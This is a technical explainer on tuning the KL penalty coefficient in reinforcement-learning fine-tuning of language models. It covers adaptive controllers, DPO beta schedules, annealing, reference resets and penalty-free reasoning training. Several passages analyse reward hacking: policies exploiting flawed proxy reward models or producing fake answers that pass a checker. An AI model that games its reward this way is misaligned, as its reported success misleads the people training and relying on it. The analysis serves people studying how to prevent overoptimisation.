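*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which introduced PPO, describes an older, similar controller that limits the divergence between the policy before and after an update, rather than the divergence from the reference model. β doubles if the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target and halves if it is less than the target divided by 1.5.

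PPO's controller therefore limits each step, but the policy's total divergence from its starting point also depends on the directions of the steps. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the distance moved. If that held throughout, 100 steps of 0.01 nats in the same direction would take the policy 100 nats from its starting point, while 100 steps in unrelated directions would take it about 1 nat away. The controller would measure 0.01 nats per step in both cases. Ziegler's controller is easy to confuse with PPO's, and Hugging Face's guide mistakenly describes it as using the KL from the previous policy. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* documentation correctly describes it as using the KL from the initial policy.

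PPO's controller can safely double β because each step's divergence starts from zero, so the next measurement shows the effect of the new coefficient. Divergence from a fixed reference, however, builds up over many updates and takes many more to reverse, so a doubling rule could change β by a large factor before the divergence had moved much.

Schulman and colleagues compared several ways of limiting PPO's policy updates on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The best adaptive KL penalty scored 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72. Clipping scored highest, at 0.82, and became the usual form of PPO. It removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% in one update.

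*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) proves that clipping has exactly the same gradient as a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample. That coefficient jumps as soon as the sample's probability has changed by more than the allowed amount, so clipping is a kind of adaptive penalty.

The explicit version is still used for robot control. In *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026), an adaptive penalty on each step controlled the KL nearly as well as an algorithm with a hard limit, using a seventh of the compute.

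### Delay, damping and anticipation

The policy starts at zero KL, well below the target, so Ziegler's controller first lowers β. If the policy takes 100 updates to get near a target of 6 nats, β falls from 0.15 to 0.02 in that time. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to a variance of 1. For a normally distributed reward with that variance, the earlier formulas give a coefficient of 0.29 to hold the policy at 6 nats. Raising β from 0.02 to 0.29 takes at least 135 updates, and the KL can overshoot the target in the meantime.

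In one of Hugging Face's runs with a larger GPT-2 model, the KL overshot its target and reached 17.5 nats, nearly three times the intended value. The immediate cause was an optimiser setting that made the early updates too large, but because of the cutoff, the controller responded no faster at 17.5 nats than it would have at 7.2. If the policy drifts far enough, the penalty can come to dominate the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports this in a PPO run with an adaptive coefficient starting at 0.05, where the reward fell partway through training.

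*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) analyses this problem for simulated robots that must reach a goal while keeping the cost of hitting hazards below a limit. The training objective subtracts a multiplier times that cost, just as β multiplies the KL. The usual method adds a fraction of the current excess cost to the multiplier after each update, so the multiplier reflects the sum of past errors. Control engineers call this integral control. It keeps adjusting the multiplier until no error remains, but the sum still includes old errors after the situation has changed, so the cost tends to swing above and below the limit.

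Stooke and colleagues use PID control, which combines three terms:

multiplier = k_P · (current error) + k_I · (sum of past errors) + k_D · (latest rise in cost)

The proportional term reacts to the current error and damps the swings. On its own it would leave a lasting error, because the multiplier would be zero whenever the cost was on target. For example, with the normal reward above, a controller that set β to 0.1 times the excess KL in nats would settle at about 8.4 nats instead of 6. The integral term removes this error. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before it crosses the limit. Stooke and colleagues make it ignore falling costs so that it does not slow their fall.

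The traditional method oscillated or overshot in most of the environments tested. Raising its integral gain enough to stop the swings also lowered the reward, because the multiplier jumped between extremes. Adding the proportional term allowed high rewards with fewer violations, and the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. PID control may not have this advantage in every setting. *Saute RL* (2022) compared it with an ordinary multiplier on other tasks and found no significant difference, even after a lot of tuning.

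Ziegler and colleagues call their rule a proportional controller because each change in log β is proportional to the error. But these changes accumulate, so the rule is integral control of log β in the terms used by Stooke and colleagues, and we should expect it to oscillate.

A simplified calculation assumes that the reward is normally distributed, so that raising β by 1% eventually lowers the KL by about 2%, and that each update closes 1% of the remaining gap to that eventual level. Near the target, the KL then oscillates with a period of about 140 updates, and each cycle is half the size of the one before. If β also rose by an extra 1% for every 1% by which the KL currently exceeded the target, each cycle would be only about 11% of the size of the one before.

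A derivative term would be harder to use for language models because it responds to the difference between two noisy measurements. At a divergence of 6 nats, with the same kind of reward, the log-ratios of single responses have a standard deviation of about 3.5 nats, so two averages of 64 responses each would differ by around 0.6 nats from chance alone. That is probably more than the real change in one update. Stooke and colleagues smoothed their measurements for the proportional and derivative terms, though smoothing adds some delay.

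### What a target fixes and what it leaves open

A target makes runs easier to compare, as Ziegler and colleagues wanted, and removes most of the dependence on the reward's scale. If every reward becomes ten times larger, the right β does too, and Ziegler's rule reaches it after about 116 extra updates at its maximum rate of change. The rule changes β by a percentage, so its gain doesn't need adjusting when the reward scale changes. Stooke and colleagues' controller adds fixed amounts instead, so they had to rescale the gradients to get the same behaviour at different reward scales.

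Policies at the same KL can differ in quality. When Ziegler and colleagues used a reward they could compute directly, their trained policies scored well below the best possible policy at the same KL, and longer training closed most of the gap. Two runs held at 6 nats may therefore score differently simply because one trained longer.

The team must still choose the target, ideally by measuring true reward at several distances from the reference model. A target does not transfer easily between tasks. At the same rate per token, 6 nats for a 24-token response would become 500 nats for a 2,000-token one.

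The starting coefficient can also need tuning. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control but still searched for a starting value between 0.2 and 0.4. It discarded runs that ended with a KL above 20 nats, because high KL tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

A more basic objection is that a controller moves the policy to the target divergence even when the reward is worthless. Suppose a reward model has learned almost nothing, so its scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. With β fixed at 0.5, the optimal policy would move only 0.02 nats from the reference instead of 2. A controller with a target of 2 nats would lower β to 0.05 and move the policy the full 2 nats to exploit score differences that mean very little. Rescaling the rewards to a variance of 1, as Ziegler and colleagues did, causes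 the same problem with a fixed coefficient.

Some target divergences are higher than the policy can reach. In the two-answer case, where the reference gives the good answer 10% of the time, even a policy that always gives it is only 2.3 nats from the reference. A controller with a target of 6 nats would keep lowering β by 2% per update, and after 350 updates β would be less than a thousandth of its starting value. By then, practically no penalty would remain to limit drift that earns no reward.

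A lower bound on β would prevent both failures, as long as the reward keeps its natural scale. The target then acts as an upper limit on the KL, and the policy approaches it only if the gain in reward outweighs the KL penalty at the minimum β. For an unreliable proxy, the β₀/λ rule from the previous section suggests where to set the lower bound. No published experiment seems to have tested a target KL combined with a lower bound on β.

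A controller also needs a penalty that moves the policy back towards the reference. With the k1 estimator in the loss, the penalty has no effect on average, so a policy above its target would stay there while β grew without limit and made the updates noisier.

### Why libraries returned to fixed values

Most recent recipes use a small fixed coefficient or none. Lambert notes in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that TRL, a widely used training library, dropped its adaptive controller when its developers rewrote the code. Open-instruct, the library behind Tulu 3, now uses a fixed 0.05. Another popular library, verl, leaves the KL loss off by default and uses a fixed coefficient of 0.001 when it is turned on, according to its *Config Explanation*. AgentScope's *trinity.algorithm.kl_fn.kl_fn module* supports adaptive control but also defaults to a fixed 0.001. PyTorch's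 reinforcement learning library still includes Ziegler's adaptive controller, and OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* offers both adaptive and fixed controllers.

Lambert gives no explicit reason for the change, but several are plausible. A controller replaces one setting with at least three: the target, the starting coefficient and the speed of adjustment. Its main benefits also matter less now. GRPO already rescales rewards within each group, and right-or-wrong rewards have a known scale. When the gold-model laws hold, ending a reinforcement learning run at half or double the best KL loses less than a tenth of the gain, so exact control adds little. Lambert also points out that rewards a program can check are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models, which weakens the case for any KL penalty.

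Adaptive coefficients still appear alongside GRPO, as in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*. *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) averages the last ten KL measurements and changes the coefficient by about 10% when the average differs from the target by more than 50%.

As printed, however, the rule in that paper works backwards. It lowers the coefficient when the KL is too high, which the paper describes as relaxing the constraint, and raises it when the KL is too low. With an ordinary KL penalty, a policy that drifted too far would then be pulled back less strongly and drift further, until the coefficient reached its lower limit. The paper compares its coefficient to the multiplier for a limit on KL, but such a multiplier has to move the other way. If the code follows the printed formula, only the limits on the coefficient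 stop it from continuing to fall or rise.

### Adaptive coefficients in direct preference optimization

In DPO, raising β does not simply add a stronger pull towards the reference, so a controller is harder to design. For one preference pair, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−β·m)),

where the margin m is the preferred response's log-ratio to the reference minus the rejected response's. Training pushes the margin up with a force of β/(1 + exp(β·m)).

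| Margin m (nats) | Push at β = 0.1 | Push at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.003 |

A higher β produces larger gradients at the start of training, but they shrink sooner. This explains why two papers describe β in opposite ways. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) says that a low β makes updates aggressive, which fits the later part of a long run. *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) says that a high β amplifies updates and causes drift, which fits the beginning. Optimisers such as Adam cancel much of the difference in overall gradient size, so the early effect may be smaller than the table suggests.

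Wu and colleagues found that the best β depends on the preference pairs. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42% to 33% when both responses in a pair were of similar quality, but a higher β helped when the rejected response came from a small model and was clearly worse. Their method therefore raises β for batches whose average margin between chosen and rejected responses is above the running average, and lowers it for the others. Setting a separate β for each pair made training unstable in their experiments.

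*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* sets β separately for each preference pair. It estimates how the policy would behave at a slightly higher and a slightly lower β by extrapolating between the outputs of the policy and the reference, without extra training. If the preferred and rejected responses separate more clearly at the lower value, it uses that value for the pair, and likewise for the higher value. The average β over the batch becomes the starting point for the next step. The paper reports better results than β-DPO, but neither method aims for a particular KL.

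Chai's method, DualLoop-DPO, has a KL target of 0.04. A slow loop smooths the measured KL, then raises the base coefficient when the smoothed value is above the target and lowers it when the value is below. To train harder on pairs that are difficult for the model, a fast loop multiplies the base coefficient by 1 + 4H, where H measures the model's uncertainty on the current batch.

Chai trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 300 preference pairs for 120 steps, and two language models judged the responses to 200 new prompts. DualLoop-DPO won 86.3% of comparisons against a fixed β and 86.0% against a β that followed a planned schedule. The win rate dropped to 78% without the smoothing and 80% without the fast loop. One judge preferred DualLoop-DPO to β-DPO in 91.3% of comparisons, but the other did so in only 63.8%. On a separate set of safety prompts, DualLoop-DPO beat the fixed β but won 30.5%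 of comparisons against the original model.

These results come from one random seed and a very short run, with no human ratings. The fixed baseline may also have been too weak. Chai tried coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and the highest did best, so a higher one might have done better still. With a base coefficient of 0.1 and H at 0.5, DualLoop-DPO would train at 0.3, which is higher than any value Chai tried.

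The slow loop also seems inconsistent with Chai's account of β. If a high β causes drift, raising it when the KL is too high would make the drift worse. The loop makes sense once margins are large and a higher β stops the push sooner, but a run of 120 steps may never reach that stage. Before relying on any controller, a team can check its direction with two short runs at different fixed coefficients, to see whether the higher β gives a lower KL.

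## Lowering the coefficient over time and resetting the reference

A controller changes β in response to the measured KL divergence, but a team can also loosen the anchor on a schedule. Annealing lowers β during a run while the reference model stays the same. A reference reset keeps β unchanged and replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy, so the penalty drops to zero and then grows again as the policy moves away from the new reference. Both methods let the policy end up further from the original model than a constant β with a fixed reference would.

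### When to relax and when to tighten

The main reason to start with a high coefficient is that reinforcement learning uses only responses that the policy samples, so a good kind of answer that becomes rare in the first hundred steps may never earn a reward again. Later in the run, a constant penalty can hinder learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a study of medical coding, explains how this happens with GRPO. As the policy becomes more consistent, more groups of responses earn identical rewards. For those groups, only the KL penalty remains, and it pulls the policy back towards a reference it has already improved on.

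An unreliable proxy is a reason to raise the coefficient over time instead, because a declining schedule weakens the anchor just as gains in proxy reward start to bring less true reward. In the invented example from the gold-model laws, true reward is d(0.6 − 0.2·log d), where d is √KL, and proxy reward is 0.7·d. One more point of proxy reward brings 0.57 points of true reward at 1 nat from the reference, 0.29 points at 7.4 nats, and none at the peak of 54.6 nats. The β₀/λ rule, with this slope as λ, gives a coefficient of 1.75β₀ at 1 nat and 3.5β₀ at 7.4 nats, and the coefficient grows without limit near the peak.

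Lowering the coefficient is therefore safer when an answer key or a program supplies the reward, since errors there need not grow with distance from the reference. With a reward model, the end of the schedule matters most. As long as the reference stays fixed, the optimal policy depends only on the current β, so a run that converges reaches the optimum for its final β, regardless of earlier values. If the schedule ends at zero, only the length of the run limits the drift. A team could instead stop lowering β at the value that matches its KL budget.

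### Schedules that end at zero

The medical-coding study trained Qwen2.5-7B to read clinical notes and assign each hospital stay one of more than 700 billing codes. Hospital records are private, so the model had probably seen little like them in pretraining. The baseline was GRPO with a constant β of 0.04. One variant removed the penalty, and another lowered β along a cosine curve,

β at step t = 0.02·(1 + cos(πt/T)),

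where T is the total number of steps. The coefficient is still 0.034 a quarter of the way through, then 0.02 at the midpoint and 0.006 at three quarters.

Removing the penalty often made training collapse, although the paper's examples of collapse come from earlier runs that started from a more lightly trained model. In small-scale tests, a run without the penalty that didn't collapse got 39.8% of codes right on a single attempt, slightly more than the 38.5% with the constant penalty and 38.2% with the declining one. This comparison leaves out the collapsed runs, so it overstates how well training without a penalty works.

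In the small runs, lowering the coefficient over time improved the training curve only near the end. The study also tested the decline on the full dataset, varying the share of the data used for supervised training before reinforcement learning. The table compares the study's best recipe, which includes the decline, with the same recipe without it.

| Share for supervised training | One attempt, no decline | One attempt, decline | Any of eight right, no decline | Any of eight right, decline |
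|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 65.3% | 60.6% |
| 90% | 54.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% | 62.2% |
| 95% | 53.0% | 54.4% | 69.4% | 64.9% |

Lowering the coefficient over time raised accuracy on a single attempt by 0.4 to 1.4 points, but lowered it by more than 4 points when the model had eight attempts. Taking the most common of the eight answers gave nearly the same accuracy with or without the change. So the lower penalty seems mostly to have concentrated the policy on answers it already favoured. That may suit billing codes, where only one answer counts. Chance could explain some of the single-attempt gains, because they are small and each figure is the best result from its experiment.

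*ReToolSQL* (2026) reports a more favourable result from training Gemma 4 E4B Instruct to write database queries. The schedule set β to 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Accuracy was about 2% higher than in a run with no penalty. Entropy, which measures how varied the policy's choices are, fell from 0.40 to 0.20 with the schedule and to 0.10 without a penalty. The unpenalised run stalled early, while the scheduled run kept learning past step 100. This supports having a penalty at the start, but it does not show that lowering the penalty helped, because neither run kept β at 0.005 throughout.

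### What a reset does to the optimum

Let π₀ be the original reference and π_i the policy at the end of stage i, with a reset after every stage. If each stage reaches its optimum, the tilts multiply, as in the repeated rounds described earlier:

π_i ∝ π₀ · exp(i·r/β).

After i stages with the reference reset between them, the optimal policy is the same as for a single stage with coefficient β/i. If β differs between stages, the values of 1/β add up, so two stages at 0.3 and one at 0.1 reach the same policy as a single stage at 0.06.

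A declining schedule of β, β/2, β/3 and so on, with the original reference throughout, therefore has the same optimum at every stage as resets with a constant β. The two objectives match even away from the optimum. Inserting the formula for π_{i−1} into the penalty turns the reset objective for stage i into

i · (E[r] − (β/i)·KL(π ‖ π₀)) + a constant.

That is the schedule's objective multiplied by i, and optimisers such as Adam largely ignore the overall scale.

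So the two methods can differ only where practice departs from this calculation. Stages usually stop before their optimum, a network may be unable to represent that optimum, and some penalties do not have the exact gradient of the KL divergence. In these cases, a reset anchors the policy to the model the previous stage actually produced, while the schedule still anchors it to the original model.

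### How a weak fixed anchor can stall

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show how large the difference can become in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They start from the fact that training can make the best response rarer while average reward rises. Suppose a policy gives three answers, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, on 17%, 70% and 13% of attempts. The average reward is 0.8. A simple policy-gradient step changes each answer's logit in proportion to its probability times its advantage over that average. The best answer has twice the advantage of the second-best but only a quarter of the probability, so its logit rises half as much. As a result, the second-best answer's share grows, while the bad answer's share shrinks and the best answer's share falls slightly.

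Huang and colleagues construct an extreme case of this effect. The original model gives the best response at least one time in six, yet simple policy-gradient training takes exponentially many steps to get close to the maximum reward, because the best response first becomes so rare that training almost stops. This happens even with exact gradients. A KL penalty towards the original model does not prevent it, because the penalty must be weak to allow a near-optimal policy, and a weak penalty has a noticeable effect only after the best response has nearly vanished.

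With resets, β can stay large. Each stage then makes only a small, well-behaved change, and the changes accumulate. If the original model needs C tries on average to produce a best response, then after T stages, each close enough to its own optimum, the average reward is within β·log(2C)/T of the maximum. For rewards between 0 and 1, with C = 10 and β = 1, getting within 0.05 of the maximum takes 60 stages.

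In this example, "close enough" means that each stage would have to end within about 0.00000009 nats of its optimum, far closer than real training is likely to get. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so resets may still work without it. The theory also assumes that the reward is correct, so it supports using resets to optimise a reward, but not to protect against a bad one.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, measured the effect of resets on mathematics problems. Their algorithm subtracts β times a response's log-ratio from its reward and trains the policy to make the result equal for all responses to a prompt, as it is at the optimum. With a fixed reference, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 33.0% on five benchmarks. Resetting the reference every 160 updates raised the average to 46.6%. At their β of 0.01, the fixed-reference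 optimum already multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(100), so the gain must have come from a change in how training moved the policy toward the optimum.

GRPO scored 42.6% with a fixed reference, so fixing the reference limits some algorithms more than others. More resets are not always better, because in Zhang and Zhang's error bound, the effect of imperfect training in each stage grows with the square of the number of stages.

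### Resets when the proxy is unreliable

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether a weaker or declining β can replace resets when the reward is a proxy. Their theory builds on the link between exploits and sharp peaks in the proxy reward. In a flat region, small changes to the network's weights barely change the expected proxy reward, and the policy rarely produces two similar responses with very different proxy scores. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, at least one score in any such pair must be wrong.

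They turn this into a lower bound. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses differ by at most s, while their proxy scores differ by more than a larger amount g. If two samples from the policy form such a pair with probability P, the proxy's loss in predicting preferences exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

2·(S(g) − S(s))²·P, where S(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

With s = 0.5, g = 2 and P = 0.1, the excess is at least 0.013. Moving to a flatter region lowers P and removes this kind of error, but the proxy can still be wrong in other ways.

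For their main test, Ackermann and colleagues used a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters to label about 278,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained proxy reward models on these labels, then used the proxies to train policies with Dr. GRPO. In the runs with resets, they reset the reference every 200 steps. They tuned β separately for each method. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, they searched between 0.03 and 0.08 with a fixed reference and between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets. The table shows how often the gold model rated a policy's summary above the human-written one.

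| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped a lot in three of the four cases. In the fourth, DPO, they changed the win rate by less than 2 points in either direction. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid.

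In experiments on Pythia 1B, no constant β matched the gold reward that resets reached at a given KL from the original model. Keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/i in stage i did better than a constant β, but not as well as resets. In another comparison, a run with resets at β = 0.3 and a run with a constant β of 0.06 had similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, roughly as the formula predicts, but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

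The two runs had therefore found different ways to earn about the same proxy score. Ackermann and colleagues think a reset keeps the policy near the good region it found in the previous stage, while a declining β does not. That fits the algebra above, where the two methods can differ only if convergence is imperfect or the penalty is inexact. Their penalty was inexact because they used the TRL library's standard KL estimate in the loss. The result also counts against Gao and colleagues' idea that β affects only how far a policy moves from the reference, not its true reward at a given distance.

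The timing of the resets supports the flatness explanation. After each reset, the gradient spiked while the proxy reward rose quickly. The gradient shrank only after the reward had levelled off, and the proxy's loss fell with it. Longer stages also gave better gold reward at a given KL, although stages of 400 steps took too much compute. Resetting as soon as the reward stops rising may therefore miss much of the benefit.

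The advantage of resets did not carry over to a broader set of instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, where GPT-4.1 Nano was the judge. The table also includes gradient regularisation, the paper's method, which penalises the squared gradient directly and uses no KL penalty.

| Qwen2.5 policy | No penalty | KL penalty | KL penalty with resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
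| 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

These runs lasted at most 1,000 steps and stopped early, so they may have left little time for resets to help.

Gradient regularisation computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny step along it, and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows which direction leads to flatter regions of the objective. Both gradients use the same responses, so the second one adds little to the total time. In one setup, it lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

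Gradient regularisation helped most when the judge was easy to fool. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen2.5 1.5B started at 37.5% accuracy. Training against a small language-model judge lowered this to 1.9% without regularisation, but raised it to 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. With an answer key instead of the judge, all three setups scored between 72% and 76%. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the KL coefficient β for the mathematics tasks, so a better value might narrow the gap between the KL penalty and gradient regularisation.

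### Resets in a long reasoning run

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001. The team reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving, and each time they also cleared the optimiser's record of past gradients.

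The first run ended with a sharp drop in scores on programming-contest problems. After the reference was reset, a second run with the same settings kept improving. Later resets often came with other changes, such as sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of 16. By the end, scores had risen by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming, 25.1% on science questions, 18.1% in instruction following and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format.

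No experiment isolates the effect of the resets, so these gains can only be attributed to the whole recipe. Even the second run changed both the reference and the optimiser's state. NVIDIA reports that the KL term can come to dominate the loss as training goes on, and that resets relieve this. Ackermann and colleagues object that if this were the explanation, a smaller β would work just as well, but in their tests it did not.

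A rough calculation also suggests that the KL penalty is unlikely to dominate at such a small coefficient. With k3 in the loss, the update to a token's log-probability is weighted by its advantage plus β·(π_ref/π − 1). At β = 0.0001, the penalty outweighs an advantage of −1 only if the reference gives that token more than 10,000 times the policy's probability. A small but steady pull toward the reference could still matter where the advantages cancel out. Clearing the optimiser's state may have helped as much as the new reference did.

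### Keeping track of the total distance

Resetting the reference removes any fixed limit on how far the policy can move from the original model. With a fixed reference, the optimal policy must score at least as well on the objective as the reference, whose KL penalty is zero. The optimal policy's KL from the reference is therefore at most its gain in reward divided by β. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, that is at most 10 nats. After a reset, this limit applies only to the KL from the newest reference.

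The KL in the training log can then greatly understate how far the policy has moved from the original model. For a normally distributed reward with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.5, each stage ends 2 nats from its own reference. After five stages, the policy is 50 nats from the original model. Adding up the five logged values gives only 10, because KL grows with the square of the distance and all five steps go in the same direction.

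Some of that distance may not increase reward. A fixed reference penalises aimless drift for the whole run, whereas a reset removes the penalty on past drift. If the policy has also forgotten abilities or learned tricks that fool the proxy, the penalty against the new reference helps to preserve those changes. A team should therefore test a checkpoint on tasks outside the training reward before making it the reference.

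A team can easily track the total KL divergence from the original model if it keeps a copy of that model, regularly samples responses from the current policy, and averages their log-ratios to the original. This takes one extra pass through the original model and no extra training. The number of stages is a cruder guide. If a team's estimate of the proxy's reliability implies a coefficient of 0.05, a run with β = 0.3 reaches its limit after six converged stages, since 0.3/6 = 0.05.

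To limit the distance as well as measure it, a team could add a weaker penalty, with coefficient β′, on divergence from the original model. If one stage ends with the original tilted by s·r, the next ends with it tilted by

(β·s + 1)/(β + β′) · r.

Repeated stages settle at s = 1/β′, the optimum for a fixed reference with coefficient β′. The stronger penalty then controls the size of each step, and the weaker one controls where the run ends. None of the studies above tested this combination.

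## Reasoning training with and without a KL penalty

Many recipes for reasoning training, where a program or an answer key checks the model's answers, have no KL penalty. DeepSeek-R1 kept a small one, but DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two open recipes from 2025, set β to zero. Recipes for agents, which work through a task over many rounds of tool use, have since dropped the penalty too. According to Lambert, GLM-5 did so to make reinforcement learning improve the model faster, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have no reference model. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also uses β = 0 to train agents that work in a computer's command line, as do the five Nemotron runs mentioned earlier.

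One reason is the memory and, to a lesser extent, the compute that a frozen reference requires. At two bytes per parameter, the reference takes up 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model and about 2 TB for a trillion-parameter model. It also has to score every sampled response, but this takes little time compared with generating the response. *Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adds one such scoring pass to GRPO. Training a 4-billion-parameter model for 200 steps took 46.6 GPU-hours with the method and 48.1 without it. The method also shortened the responses, which offset the extra work, but the scoring pass was evidently a small part of the total.

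Another reason is that learning to reason at length takes a model far from where it started. If a 10,000-token response drifts by an average of 0.01 nats per token, it ends up 100 nats from the reference. A penalty summed over tokens then subtracts 5 points from the reward at β = 0.05 and 0.1 points at β = 0.001, while a correct answer adds 1. This is a good argument against the coefficients common in preference training, but a weak one against very small coefficients.

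The third reason, that checked answers are harder to exploit than a reward model, matters most for true reward.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward tolerates a weak anchor

Suppose the reference model gives a good answer to a prompt 10% of the time and a fake, a wrong answer that the scorer mistakenly rewards, 0.01% of the time. All its other answers score 0. A right-or-wrong check gives both the good answer and the fake a score of 1. A reward model's scores aren't capped at 1, so it might give the fake 1.5. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the good answer in each case.

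| β | Fake scores 1 | Fake scores 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86% | 85% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 87% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 4% |

Under the check, both answers gain the same factor of exp(1/β), so the good answer stays 1,000 times as common as the fake at every β. Under the reward model, the fake gains an extra factor of exp(0.5/β). When β is below about 0.07, this extra factor exceeds 1,000, so the fake becomes more common than the good answer, and lowering β further replaces more good answers with fakes.

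The same reasoning applies to checks that accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones. As β falls, the optimal policy's true success rate on a prompt keeps rising as long as the check accepts a larger share of the reference's correct answers than of its wrong ones. This is the earlier condition that J is positive, applied to each prompt separately. If it holds, the KL penalty isn't needed to keep true reward from peaking and then falling.

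A policy's success rate can rise even while it cheats often, especially on hard prompts. Suppose the reference solves a problem one time in 1,000 and produces a fake solution that passes the check one time in 100. As β falls, the optimal policy's success rate approaches 9%, about ninety times the reference's rate, but the other 91% of its answers are fakes, and a habit of faking may carry over to other prompts. Reducing the ratio of fakes to correct answers at the optimum requires a better check, because a KL penalty does not change it.

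### What happens when the penalty is removed

Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with β = 0.001 and with no KL penalty, using three rewards. The first was given only for correct answers. The second added a bonus for short responses. The third added their own bonus, which measures how much more predictable a response becomes when the model is given the question. This bonus tends to favour short, relevant answers. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks and average response length in tokens.

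| Reward | Accuracy, β = 0.001 | Accuracy, β = 0 | Length, β = 0.001 | Length, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.4% | 54.0% | 763 | 779 |
| Correctness and brevity | 52.6% | 52.8% | 572 | 634 |
| Correctness and predictability | 54.1% | 53.3% | 602 | 560 |

These differences are too small to support firm conclusions. Given the number of test questions, the standard error of a difference between two averages is up to about 0.6 points, not counting variation between training runs. Most of the 0.6-point gain in the first row comes from one benchmark, GSM-symbolic.

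Removing the penalty lowered accuracy only in the third row. Han and colleagues suggest that their bonus dominates this reward. Without a penalty, the policy would then optimize the bonus more strongly and lose some accuracy, which would also explain the shorter responses. One run does not establish this, but when Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the bonus alone in a separate experiment, accuracy fell from 53% to 21% and the average response shrank from 765 tokens to 84. Their standard settings include β = 0.001, so a penalty of that size offers little protection when the reward does not depend on correctness.

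*iGRPO* (2026) finds similarly small differences. In its method, the model drafts several solutions, gets the best one back in its prompt, and trains on its attempts to improve on it. A coefficient of 0.0001 gave the highest score, 70.23%, but all the settings tested, including zero, scored about the same, and the main experiments used no penalty. Even the best setting was close to having no anchor, since by the earlier calculation for NVIDIA's long run, a coefficient of 0.0001 hardly affects a token unless the policy has made it thousands of times rarer than under the reference model.

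Ivison and colleagues report a clearer trade-off. Their training runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe, but the reward was lower overall than in runs without one, so they left it out. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, and a lower training reward does not necessarily mean a worse model. Still, the comparison provides evidence from long, many-step training, which the mathematics experiments leave out.

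In the medical-coding study described earlier, removing the penalty often led to collapse, and ReToolSQL's run without a penalty stalled early. Both studies involved specialised tasks. The mathematics runs above used models and problems for which training was already stable, so a penalty that mainly prevents instability could not have helped much.

### What restrains a run without a penalty

Setting β to zero removes one limit on how far a policy moves, but others remain, including the learning rate. Ivison and colleagues train for 500 steps with a learning rate of 0.000001, and their optimiser usually changes each weight by about that amount or less at each update. If there is one update per step, few weights can move by much more than 0.0005 over the run. The KL can still be large, because small changes to many weights can add up to a large change in behaviour.

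Besides clipping, which limits the size of each update, a run can use early stopping to limit the number of updates. Ivison and colleagues test a checkpoint every 100 steps on the Terminal-Bench Lite benchmark and keep the best one, so a collapse late in the run wastes computing time but doesn't spoil the final model. Gao and colleagues' experiments suggested early stopping as an alternative to a KL penalty.

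A right-or-wrong reward also limits how much the policy changes. When every response in a group gets the same reward, the advantages are all zero, so without a penalty the policy stops training on problems it has mastered. With a reward model, it would keep training on those problems, because two equally good responses rarely get exactly the same score. If GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, even scores of 0.70 and 0.71 produce a full-sized training signal.

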